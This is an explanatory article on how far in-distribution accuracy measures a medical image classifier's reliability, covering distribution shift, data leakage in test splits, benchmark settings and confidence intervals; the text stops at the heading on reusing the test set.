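# In-distribution accuracy as a measure of a model's reliability

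## What in-distribution accuracy is and what reliability means

In-distribution accuracy is the share of a machine-learning model's answers that are correct when it is tested on new data from the same source as its training data. Machine-learning researchers have long used it as their standard measure. A buyer who sees the figure in a product sheet may well take it for a broader measure of how reliable the product is.

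Suppose a developer wants a classifier that sorts medical images into "tumour" and "no tumour". It collects images from one machine, scanner A, along with each patient's confirmed diagnosis, and trains the classifier on most of them. It holds out the images of 1,000 patients, 500 with a tumour and 500 without, and tests the classifier on them after training. The classifier gets 950 of the 1,000 patients right, so its in-distribution accuracy is 95%.

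### The distribution behind the score

Let X be an image and Y its diagnosis. The data distribution of scanner A, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of image and diagnosis that the scanner could produce. It covers how common tumours are among the patients, what the tumours look like, and how bright or grainy the images are. Nobody can write this distribution down. The developer only has samples from it, and usually assumes that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that one patient's image and diagnosis carry no information about another patient's, and identically distributed means that all patients come from the same P(X, Y). Two scans of one patient break independence, and a software upgrade of the scanner midway through the collection can mean that the samples are no longer identically distributed.

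*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers commonly split their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an image into an answer. They use the validation set during training to monitor progress and catch overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training images that do not recur in others. They use the test set, here the 1,000 patients, only after training, to measure performance on unseen cases.

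Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model if they come from the distribution that produced its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. These distributions are unknown and can't be compared directly, so in practice "in-distribution" means from the same source and collected in the same way. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for models that have to work on new sources, has an ID and an OOD test set for every dataset. One dataset contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumour in patches from hospitals not used in training. ID and OOD accuracy can differ widely. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a model had 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from its training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from two other hospitals.

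### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy counts every error alike, which a doctor would not. Sensitivity is the share of tumour patients whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If the 50 errors on scanner A are 25 missed tumours and 25 false alarms, both figures are 475 out of 500, or 95%. But 50 missed tumours and no false alarms would also leave 950 correct answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 100%. If p is the share of patients who have a tumour, then

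accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

In the test set p is one half, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. From the 95% accuracy, a reader can work out only that the two add up to 190%.

Sensitivity is a probability among diseased patients only, and specificity is a probability among healthy patients only. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* explains that, apart from sampling noise, neither therefore depends on how many patients of each kind a study tests, whereas accuracy does, through p.

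Most classifiers compute a score for each image, and the developer picks a threshold above which the answer is "tumour". A lower threshold catches more tumours but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for all possible thresholds, and AUC is the area under that curve. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The scanner A test set has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 would mean that the classifier ranks 245,000 of them correctly (counting a tie as half). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

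AUC does not depend on any particular threshold, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* lists among its properties. This makes AUC convenient for comparing models but somewhat risky for a hospital to rely on, because the hospital has to use one threshold. If a different scanner raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the old threshold would flag more healthy people.

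### Three ways a distribution can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. The standard classification of shifts is based on factoring P(X, Y) into P(X) and P(Y|X). In tumour detection, P(X) is how often each image occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely a tumour is given the image.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives this definition and lists differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the common causes in medical imaging. For example, a brain-tumour model trained on sharp images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner may then have to work on images from an ordinary clinic's 1.5-tesla scanners.

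Label shift, which medical papers often call prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the disease, while tumours and healthy tissue look the same as before. Suppose a classifier moves from a cancer centre, where half the patients have a tumour, to a screening programme, where one in a hundred does. The formula above gives its new accuracy, which can change even though the model has not. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 100% specificity goes from 95% to 99.9%, though it still misses one tumour in ten. One with 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity goes from 95% to 90.1%.

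Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same image now has a different correct answer. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres in one international project that follow slightly different annotation policies or grading scales. If pathologists at one hospital call a certain borderline lesion a tumour and those at another do not, a classifier that has perfectly learned the first hospital's practice will get those lesions wrong at the second. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the images again.

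Papers disagree on how to classify a change of scanner. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* both classify it as covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues treat it separately, as acquisition shift. They add a third quantity, Z, the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. A new scanner changes P(X|Z), the way anatomy becomes an image. In their scheme, covariate shift corresponds roughly to a change in the patients themselves.

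The choice of term matters because "covariate shift" implies that a given image means the same thing everywhere, which may not hold when the scanner changes. If scanner B renders healthy tissue as bright as scanner A renders tumours, the same bright patch indicates a tumour on scanner A and healthy tissue on scanner B, so P(Y|X) has changed along with P(X). The neutral term "scanner shift" leaves open which factors have changed.

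In practice, moving a model from one site to another also tends to involve several kinds of shift at once. In Castro and colleagues' brain-tumour example, the research patients are mostly older people, so the clinic's patients have different brains and a different mix of tumour types, and the clinic's scanner also has a different magnet. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in image quality can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. The two shifts need different remedies, and a correction for one can fail when the other is the cause.

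### Two meanings of reliability

Engineers define reliability as a probability. In *RELIABILITY*, a short NASA guide by Adams, it is the probability that an item does its intended job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A reliability statement that lacks any of these parts is incomplete. Adams gives the example of an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as required for the next ten hours in flight. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives essentially the same definition and the symbol R(t₁, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the period.

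The 95% figure fits most of that template. The job is to label an image correctly, the conditions are scanner A and its patients, and the probability is 0.95. Only the time is missing. Adams allows for items that have no meaningful running time, such as a car starter, which either works or fails each time someone turns the key. If each image is treated like one turn of the key, 95% is the estimated chance of success per image, which is the closest that accuracy comes to reliability in the engineer's sense.

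Reliability means working without failing over a whole stretch of work, which 95% accuracy does not guarantee. If errors are independent, the chance that the classifier gets through 20 patients like those in the test without a mistake is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. For 50 patients, it is about 8%. Testing on one batch of images also doesn't measure how the classifier will perform next year, when the scanner may have new software.

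Adams gives another example that applies to averages in general. Two manufacturers sell products with the same mean life of 100 hours. Product A's failure times follow an exponential distribution, and product B's follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours. The chance of surviving a ten-hour mission is 90.5% for A and 98.8% for B, a difference that a customer could not work out from the mean alone.

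AI policy has since adopted the engineering definition. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, uses it almost word for word and extends the period to the system's entire lifetime. It defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true values, and calls for every accuracy figure to come with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. A test set of 1,000 patients from scanner A may not meet that requirement for a hospital with scanner B. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability. A reliability claim, it argues, also needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds) and evidence, which remains valid only while those conditions hold. The definition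 of failure is still open in the tumour case, where a missed tumour is a failure but a hospital might also count a confident answer on an image too blurred to read.

The second meaning of reliability comes from machine learning itself. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, a project at Google and the University of Oxford, took the word from reliability engineering and defined it as the ability of a model to work consistently across real-world settings. The stated time drops out, and the range of settings takes its place. They sorted what they wanted from a model into three areas and devised ten types of task, over 40 datasets, to test them:

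| Area | Types of task | What one of them would mean for the tumour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | calibration, selective prediction, open set recognition, label uncertainty | Calibration: of the images to which it gives an 80% chance of tumour, about 80% do show one |
| Robust generalisation | in-distribution generalisation, covariate shift, subpopulation shift | Covariate shift: it keeps its accuracy on images of a different quality |
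| Adaptation | active learning, few-shot learning, few-shot uncertainty | Few-shot learning: it adjusts to scanner B after a handful of labelled images |

Tran and colleagues call a model reliable if it does well in all three areas at once, without special tuning for each task. In-distribution accuracy is part of just one of the ten types of task, which also includes measures of how good the model's stated probabilities are. One of their medical image datasets contains retina scans that show varying degrees of diabetic eye disease. Along with an ordinary in-distribution test set, it has one split with scans from a different country and another with more severe grades of the disease than any in training.

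A model with high in-distribution accuracy is not necessarily well calibrated or robust too. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared five properties across more than 500 models and three image tasks, one of them the tumour patches from *WILDS*. The properties were in-distribution accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs, calibration, and the ability to recognise foreign inputs. After removing the average effect of each training approach, the researchers calculated R² for every pair of properties. R² is the share of the variation in one property that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2, although accuracy and calibration were related on the tumour data.

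Corso and colleagues define robustness as the ratio of accuracy after the shift to accuracy before it, so a weak correlation with robustness does not mean that accuracy before and after the shift are unrelated. They also warn that the pattern may hold only in the range of scores their models reached. Still, the result is decent evidence against inferring the other four properties from the first.

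Newer work has applied the same approach to AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that large recent gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

A hospital considering whether to buy the tumour classifier may have only one figure to judge it by, its 95% accuracy on scanner A. The hospital can't simply install the program and measure its accuracy in use because, as Castro and colleagues point out, clinical images don't come with the right answer attached. It then has to judge what the 95% figure justifies believing about the next patient on scanner A and the first patient on scanner B.

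## How the test set is built

The conclusions a hospital can draw from the 95% depend on how the developer built the test set. Two developers with the same images and network can report accuracies of 66% and 94% if the first splits the data by patient and the second splits it by image.

### From images to a score

The developer first decides what counts as one case. A CT or MRI examination is a stack of slices, each an image of one layer of the body. A pathology slide holds a thin section of stained tissue, and its digital image can be several gigabytes, so developers usually cut it into small square patches, also called tiles. One patient may supply dozens of slices or thousands of patches. A model can classify any of these units, and the developer can still split the data by a larger one. For example, the model can classify single slices while the developer keeps all of a patient's slices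 together in either the training set or the test set.

The developer also records at least the patient, scanner and hospital for each case. Developers need the patient's identity to keep one person's images together, and the scanner to tell which distribution the data represent. The recorded source is sometimes coarse. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) grouped images from seven public X-ray, CT and MRI collections by scanner manufacturer. In several collections they compared one manufacturer with all the others pooled, so "the same source" could cover many different machines.

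Guo and colleagues then separated each collection by manufacturer and randomly assigned two thirds of the patients in each group to training, one sixth to validation and one sixth to testing. At these proportions, if scanner A has 1,000 test patients, it has 6,000 patients in total, including 4,000 for training.

A random split keeps the training and test sets alike even when the source of the data has changed. If scanner A had a software upgrade halfway through the collection, both sets will contain images from before and after the upgrade in roughly the same proportions. A developer who trained on the earlier patients and tested on the later ones might well get a lower score, but that score would be a better guide to the model's accuracy on next year's patients.

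Chance also affects the score. Guo and colleagues ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. A model trained and tested on images from GE scanners had a mean AUC of 0.942 for tumours in head and neck CT, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the runs. A model trained and tested on images from Siemens scanners had a mean AUC of 0.791 for the stage of breast cancers in MRI, with a standard deviation of 0.138. A single run of the breast cancer experiment could easily have produced 0.65 or 0.93.

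The developer uses the validation set to choose the model's settings, such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold. For its lymph-node dataset, *WILDS* tried nine combinations of two settings and kept the best. The best combination's validation score is usually a little too high, because it was chosen partly for suiting those particular cases. Suppose 20 versions of the tumour classifier all had a true accuracy of 95% and made their errors independently. The highest score among them on 1,000 patients would average about 96.3%, by luck alone. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The developer therefore needs a separate test set and should score the finished model on it only once.

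If the validation set comes from scanner A, the developer will pick the version of the model that performs best on scanner A. *WILDS* aimed for good performance on new sources, so it chose its settings using data from sources outside the training set, which slightly lowered its in-distribution scores.

### Leakage when the split is finer than the patient

Suppose that each of the 6,000 patients has 20 slices and that the developer shuffles all 120,000 slices before splitting them. For any test slice, each of the patient's 19 other slices has a two-thirds chance of landing in the training set. The chance that none of them does is (1/3)¹⁹, or less than one in a billion. Almost every test patient is therefore also a training patient, with the same diagnosis. The model can get the diagnosis right without recognising a tumour, by recognising the patient, say from the shape of the skull, and repeating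 the diagnosis from the training slices.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates the score. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) list several ways this can happen in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. A developer who makes rotated or mirrored copies of the images before splitting the dataset may train on a copy of a test image. A developer also uses the test labels when choosing the model's input features on the whole dataset or tuning its settings on the test set.

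Yagis and colleagues measured what a slice-level split does to the score. They trained three networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people on single slices of brain MRI. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. In one version they kept all of a person's slices in the same part, and in the other they shuffled the slices. These are the test accuracies of one of the networks, ResNet-18:

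| Task and dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 68.7% | 96.9% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48.1% | 96.1% |
| Parkinson's, a private clinical dataset | 34 | 51.4% | 92.6% |
| OASIS with randomly assigned diagnoses | 200 | 50.8% | 93.7% |

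Half of the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. On both Parkinson's datasets, the network had learned nothing that helped it classify a new person, yet it scored more than 92% under the slice-level split. Cutting the Alzheimer's sample from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy under the person-level split, as expected with less training data, but accuracy under the slice-level split stayed at 99%.

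For the last row of the table, Yagis and colleagues randomly labelled each person in the OASIS dataset "patient" or "healthy", so the images contained no information about the label. Accuracy on a sound test would then be near 50%. With the slice-level split it was still 93.7%, which the network could only have reached by matching slices from the same person.

The inflation is probably somewhat smaller in models that overfit less. With the person-level split, ResNet-18 fitted its training data almost perfectly on all five datasets with real diagnoses but did far worse on new people. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised the person-level scores and narrowed the gap. Reducing it could not have raised the person-level scores for the random labels.

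Tumour images show the same effect. *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) ran the random-label check on BreaKHis, a collection of breast tumour images, and scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With random labels, one classifier had an MCC of 0.354 when the tiles were split individually and −0.065 when they were split by patient. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports the largest inflation in that study as 41%, while *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports it as 41 percentage points. A score of 50% would rise to 70.5% by the first figure and to 91% by the second.

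Keeping each slide entirely on one side of the split is not enough if a patient has several slides. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* cites a reanalysis of a prominent lung cancer model whose apparent performance collapsed when the researchers split the slides by patient. A split by patient can still leave slides from the same hospital on both sides. That is right for a claim about new patients on scanner A, who will come from the same hospital, but it would be another leak for a claim about other hospitals.

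The mistake has been common in research on brain disease. Yagis and colleagues found nine earlier studies that had clearly split their MRI data by slice, with reported accuracies between 90% and almost 100%. One reported 96.25% on the OASIS data. When Yagis and colleagues tested a similar network on the same dataset, it scored about 97% with a slice-level split and 66% with a person-level one. A more recent review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that about 31% of the studies it covered used slices or patches. Studies that fed these to convolutional networks, the usual kind of image network, seldom reported a split by person, so readers can't tell whether their scores are inflated.

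### New patches from known slides

Even a carefully documented benchmark can compute its in-distribution score on patches from the same slides as its training data. Camelyon17-WILDS, the lymph-node dataset in *WILDS*, consists of patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches. The fourth supplies 34,904 patches for out-of-distribution validation. The fifth supplies the 85,054 patches of the out-of-distribution test set, and this hospital was chosen because its patches looked the most different. The in-distribution set has 33,560 patches, all from the same 30 slides as the training patches.

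The score on these 33,560 patches therefore measures accuracy on new patches from known slides, though some of them overlap heavily with training images. Each patch measures 96 × 96 pixels, and its label depends on whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour. Patches are spaced 32 pixels apart, so direct neighbours share two thirds of their pixels. About one in ten of the patches from these slides went into the in-distribution set. In the middle of a large tumour, nearly every patch is in the dataset, including the four direct neighbours of a test patch. The chance that a random draw of this size puts all four in the test set too is about one in 10,000. Otherwise, the model has trained on at least one image that shares two thirds of its pixels with the test patch.

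*WILDS* labels this set "Validation (ID)" and provides no in-distribution test set for the five hospitals. It explains that in practice nobody would have labels for a random selection of patches from a slide but not for the rest. Two things change between the in-distribution score and the score at the fifth hospital, the hospital and whether the model was trained on other patches from the same slides, and the difference between the scores doesn't show how much each contributes.

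The dataset records which slide each patch came from, so a researcher could instead hold out whole slides, such as two from each training hospital. The score would then apply to new slides from those hospitals, but six slides are a very small sample, even if they contain thousands of patches. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* more directly measures the gap between performance within a slide and across slides.

### Five in-distribution settings

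Even with a clean split, researchers who want to know how much harm a shift does have to choose what to compare the out-of-distribution score with. Write acc(A→B) for the accuracy of a model trained on scanner A and tested on scanner B. The usual comparison is acc(A→A) − acc(A→B), which changes the test images along with the relation between training and test data. Scanner B may simply have harder cases. The difference can be split into two parts:

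acc(A→A) − acc(A→B) = [acc(A→A) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)].

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on images from the scanner it was trained on, so it reflects how much harder scanner B's images are to learn and classify. The second compares a model trained on scanner B with one trained on scanner A, using the same test images from scanner B, so it measures the accuracy lost to the shift. If the tumour classifier scores 95% on scanner A and 80% on scanner B, and a model trained on scanner B scores 88% there, then 7 of the 15 points lost are due to harder images and 8 to the shift.

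*WILDS* makes this argument with the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect whatever region the model was trained on. *In-distribution* should therefore refer to the target, the distribution on which the model will be used, if the purpose is to isolate the effect of a shift. Since the data often don't allow this, the benchmark distinguishes five settings:

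| Setting | Training data | Test data | Same as in the out-of-distribution test | Datasets in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | target | target | test set | 0 |
| Mixed-to-test | source and some of the target | target | test distribution | 4 |
| Train-to-train | source | source | model | 3 |
| Average | source, with all its subgroups | all subgroups | model; only the summary changes, from the worst subgroups to the average | 2 |
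| Random split | random part of source and target pooled | another random part of the pool | size of the training set | 1 |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but it needs as many labelled training images from scanner B as from scanner A. None of the ten datasets has that much target data. Mixed-to-test needs less, because the researcher moves only part of the target data into the training set. The model then has to fit both sources at once, which may lower its accuracy on the target, so this setting can understate the accuracy a model could reach there. It does show whether one model can perform well on both sources.

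The 95% figure comes from the train-to-train setting. This setting is simple, since the developer can use one model for both tests, and it is fair if source and target are equally difficult. *WILDS* considers that assumption reasonable for its wildlife photographs, which come from 323 camera traps divided at random between the sets. Data from two scanners may not be equally difficult. The average setting is a special case of train-to-train for benchmarks that measure out-of-distribution performance by the score on the subgroups where the model does worst. A random split of the pooled data is also simple, but its test set mixes source and target, so differences in difficulty can again distort the comparison.

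The choice of setting can change the result considerably. RxRx1-WILDS, a dataset in *WILDS*, has microscope images of cells from 51 batches of experiments, and the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. A model trained on 33 of the batches got 35.9% right on other images from those batches and 29.9% on new batches, a gap of 6 points. When half of the images from the new batches were included in a training set of the same size, accuracy on the other half rose to 39.8%, a gap of 9.9 points. *WILDS* attributes the difference between 35.9% and 39.8% mainly to the mix of cell types. The test images from the 33 training batches included slightly more of a rare type on which the model did badly, and this hid part of the effect of the shift.

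Both of these in-distribution figures have a flaw. The laboratory photographed each well, a small compartment holding cells with a single treatment, at two spots. In both settings, the model was trained on images from one spot and tested on images from the other, so it may have recognised some of the wells.

For Camelyon17-WILDS, the main results use the train-to-train comparison, with test patches from slides that were also used in training. As a check, *WILDS* also moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the shift and not from the hospital's images being especially hard.

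A hospital with scanner B has less use for this distinction than a researcher does, because if the classifier gets 80% right there, the hospital gets 80% accuracy whatever the reason. The distinction becomes useful when the hospital wants to improve that accuracy. In the invented example, training on images from scanner B could recover up to 8 of the 15 points, and the other 7 would need something else, such as sharper images.

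### Leaving one scanner out

Developers who have data from several scanners can choose whether the test set contains familiar scanners or a new one. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the scans, so every scanner is likely to appear in both training and test data. In leave-one-scanner-out cross-validation, the developer holds out all the scans from one scanner, trains on the rest, tests on the held-out scans, and repeats this for each scanner.

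Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, compared the two methods on scans of a phantom, an artificial body printed in iodine ink on paper from a real patient's CT scan. They scanned it on 13 machines from four manufacturers at eight Swiss centres. The task was to recognise whether a small block of the printed liver showed normal tissue, a cyst, a metastasis or a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). They trained a small classifier on image features from SwinUNETR, a large network pretrained on CT scans, and obtained the following mean accuracies:

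| Training scanners | Test scanner | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 13 | one of the 13 | 99.8% |
| 12 | the one left out | 98.5% |
| 1 | a different one | 81.9% |

The error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.5% when the test scanner is new, and to 18.1% when the model has also learned from only one scanner. The tumour classifier, trained on scanner A alone, is in the same situation as the model in the bottom row. But the drop depends on the features. With two other sets of features, one designed by hand, accuracy was 92.0% and 94.9% after training on one scanner, and 98.6% and 99.8% after training on 12. Amirian and colleagues consider the task rather easy because all the methods came close to perfect.

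The design isolates the effect of the scanner, because the team scanned the same phantom on all 13 machines. For the same reason, none of the three figures applies to new patients. The blocks of liver came from the same positions in every scan, so the training data already included the test tissue, imaged on other scanners. The team also scanned the phantom up to ten times on each machine with identical settings, which made ordinary cross-validation easier still, because most test scans had near-copies in the training data.

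The scanner left out was not always very different from those in the training data. Six of the 13 scanners were made by Siemens, including two pairs of the same model, so when one of a pair was left out, the other stayed in the training data. Amirian and colleagues warn that scans from the same manufacturer resemble each other and can bias the evaluation. A stricter test would leave out all the scanners from one manufacturer.

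A developer may also have good reason to include every scanner in both the training and test sets. In *Pan-tumor CAnine cuTaneous Cancer Histology (CATCH) dataset*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) collected 350 slides of skin tumours from 282 dogs. For practical reasons, they digitised 303 slides on one Leica scanner and 47 on another, very similar one. They split the slides by dog (245 for training, 35 for validation and 70 for testing) and kept each scanner's share of the slides similar in the training and test sets.

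Wilm and colleagues then trained a network to outline the different tissues and scored it with the Jaccard coefficient, the area that both the network and the pathologist marked divided by the total area that either marked. The mean was 0.7026 on the first scanner and 0.6986 on the second. Both scanners were in-distribution because both had contributed training slides, and the near-equal scores show that one model could serve both. The second mean probably comes from only about nine slides, if the shares matched exactly.

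If all 47 slides from the second scanner had gone into the test set, they would have been out-of-distribution, and the score would have measured how well the model performs on slides from an unfamiliar scanner. The balanced split is more useful to a laboratory that owns one of the two scanners, but a laboratory with a third scanner learns little from it. Wilm and colleagues left the question of performance on other scanners to a multi-scanner dataset they were preparing.

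### When the model is pretrained

The phrase "the same distribution as the training data" assumes that the developer knows the training data. Many developers now start from a model that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of images and adapt it with their own images, which may be the only training data they know. In the phantom study, leaving a scanner out removed its scans from the small classifier's training data. But SwinUNETR had already been trained on a large set of CT images, which may have included other scans from the same model of scanner, so it is unclear whether that scanner counts as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

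The effect of overlap between the pretraining data and the test set depends on what they share. If the pretraining data include other patients from scanner B, the classifier may do well on scanner B partly for that reason. This benefit will extend to scanner B's future patients, but the score is no longer evidence about scanners the model wasn't trained on. If the pretraining data include the test patients themselves, the score is inflated, because future patients won't be in those data. This can happen even when the pretraining used no diagnoses, because the model may have learned the look of those particular images, which makes them easier to classify later.

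*WILDS* deals with the problem by keeping two leaderboards for Camelyon17-WILDS, one for models trained from scratch and one that allows pretrained ones. Pretraining on more data doesn't remove information about the source, either. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* reports that researchers have found that current pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many slides, still carry a signature of the institution that supplied the tissue.

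In language models, the corresponding problem is benchmark contamination. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a correct answer comes from ability or memory. Models that answer written questions about images can have both problems. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* checked such models in pathology for leakage at the patient and institution levels together, while earlier audits had looked at one level at a time.

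The developer of the tumour classifier could ask the supplier of the pretrained model which hospitals and scanners its training images came from. If the supplier can't say, the safest choice is to test on patients first scanned after the pretraining data were collected.

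## What the score guarantees

If the developer has avoided these problems, the 1,000 test patients are new to the classifier and each supplies one image. The 95% is then an estimate of the classifier's true accuracy on scanner A, the share of all the images the scanner could produce that it would classify correctly. The true accuracy is also the probability that it classifies a randomly chosen new patient's image correctly. Nobody can observe the true accuracy, but the developer can calculate a range in which it probably lies.

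### The margin of error around 95%

Give each test patient a 1 if the classifier is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the mean of these 1,000 numbers. If the true accuracy is p, each number has a variance of p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent ones has a standard deviation, or standard error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Substituting 0.95 for the unknown p gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of accuracies measured on samples of this size fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is 1.35 points either way. To halve the margin, the developer would need four times as many patients.

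This shortcut fails when accuracy is near 100%. A classifier that got all 1,000 patients right would have a standard error of zero, as if it could never make a mistake. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. For the tumour classifier, which got 950 patients right, the interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%. If the true accuracy were at the lower end, the classifier would have about a 2.5% chance of getting 950 or more right. If it were at the upper end, the classifier would have about a 2.5% chance of getting 950 or fewer right. The confidence level, also 95%, describes the method. If many developers each tested a classifier on fresh patients and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy of the classifier tested.

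Hoeffding's bound is cruder but easier to use in planning. With n patients, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 patients and a 5% chance, ε is 4.3 points, so the interval around a measured accuracy of 95% runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. The interval is this wide because the bound has to hold for any true accuracy, including 50%, where measured scores vary most.

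The same bound gives the number of patients a test needs. For T models, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a test-set size of ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), where δ is the accepted chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε. With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 5%, one model needs about 740 patients and 20 models need about 1,340. The number of patients needed therefore grows slowly with the number of models, as long as nobody used the earlier models' scores to design the later ones.

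### When the interval holds

These calculations assume a fixed model, independent test cases, no selection on the test set, and future cases from the same distribution. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that whoever or whatever judges the answers must identify failures accurately. For an image classifier, this means the labels must be right.

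If the vendor updates the classifier, the interval still describes the old version. Suppose the update corrects 30 of the 50 errors but causes 40 new ones. Accuracy falls to 94%, but a vendor who rechecked only the 50 known errors would find 30 of them fixed and miss the 40 new ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in ordinary software. In their view, the only way to be confident that a repair hasn't introduced a new fault is to run the program for a long time without seeing one.

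If the next patient comes from another distribution, the interval can be far from the true accuracy. In the invented example, accuracy on scanner B is 80%, more than 13 points below the interval's lower end. Testing on 100,000 patients from scanner A would narrow the interval around 95% but would not move it closer to 80%.

### Many patches from few slides

Patches from the same slide aren't independent test cases. The in-distribution set of Camelyon17-WILDS has 33,560 patches from only 30 slides. Suppose a model gets 96.6% of them right, the figure from *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. The standard formula, which assumes independence, gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points. But one slide with an unusually pale stain could cause hundreds of errors, so the patches carry less information than if each came from a separate slide.

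The loss depends on how many patches each slide has, m, and on the correlation r between the right-or-wrong scores of two patches from the same slide. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. The sum of a slide's m scores has a variance of mσ² from the individual patches plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the slide's mean score:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of patches by it gives the effective number of independent cases. With 33,560 patches on 30 slides, m is about 1,119, and the results for several assumed correlations are:

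| Correlation within a slide | Design effect | Effective cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33,560 | 0.2 points |
| 0.01 | 12 | about 2,760 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 113 | about 300 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 560 | about 60 | 4.6 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, more than triples the margin. Cutting more patches from the same slides hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed the number of slides divided by r. With 30 slides and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 300, and with 60 slides it would be 600. Instead of guessing r, a researcher can calculate the accuracy on each slide and measure how much it varies. The formula also assumes that every slide has the same number of patches, and an uneven spread usually widens the margin further.

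The margin of 0.2 points applies only to other patches from the same 30 slides. A hospital wants to know how accurate the model will be on the next patient's slide, and a margin for that has to include the variation between slides. If training on these slides inflated the score, neither margin accounts for it.

### Reusing the test set

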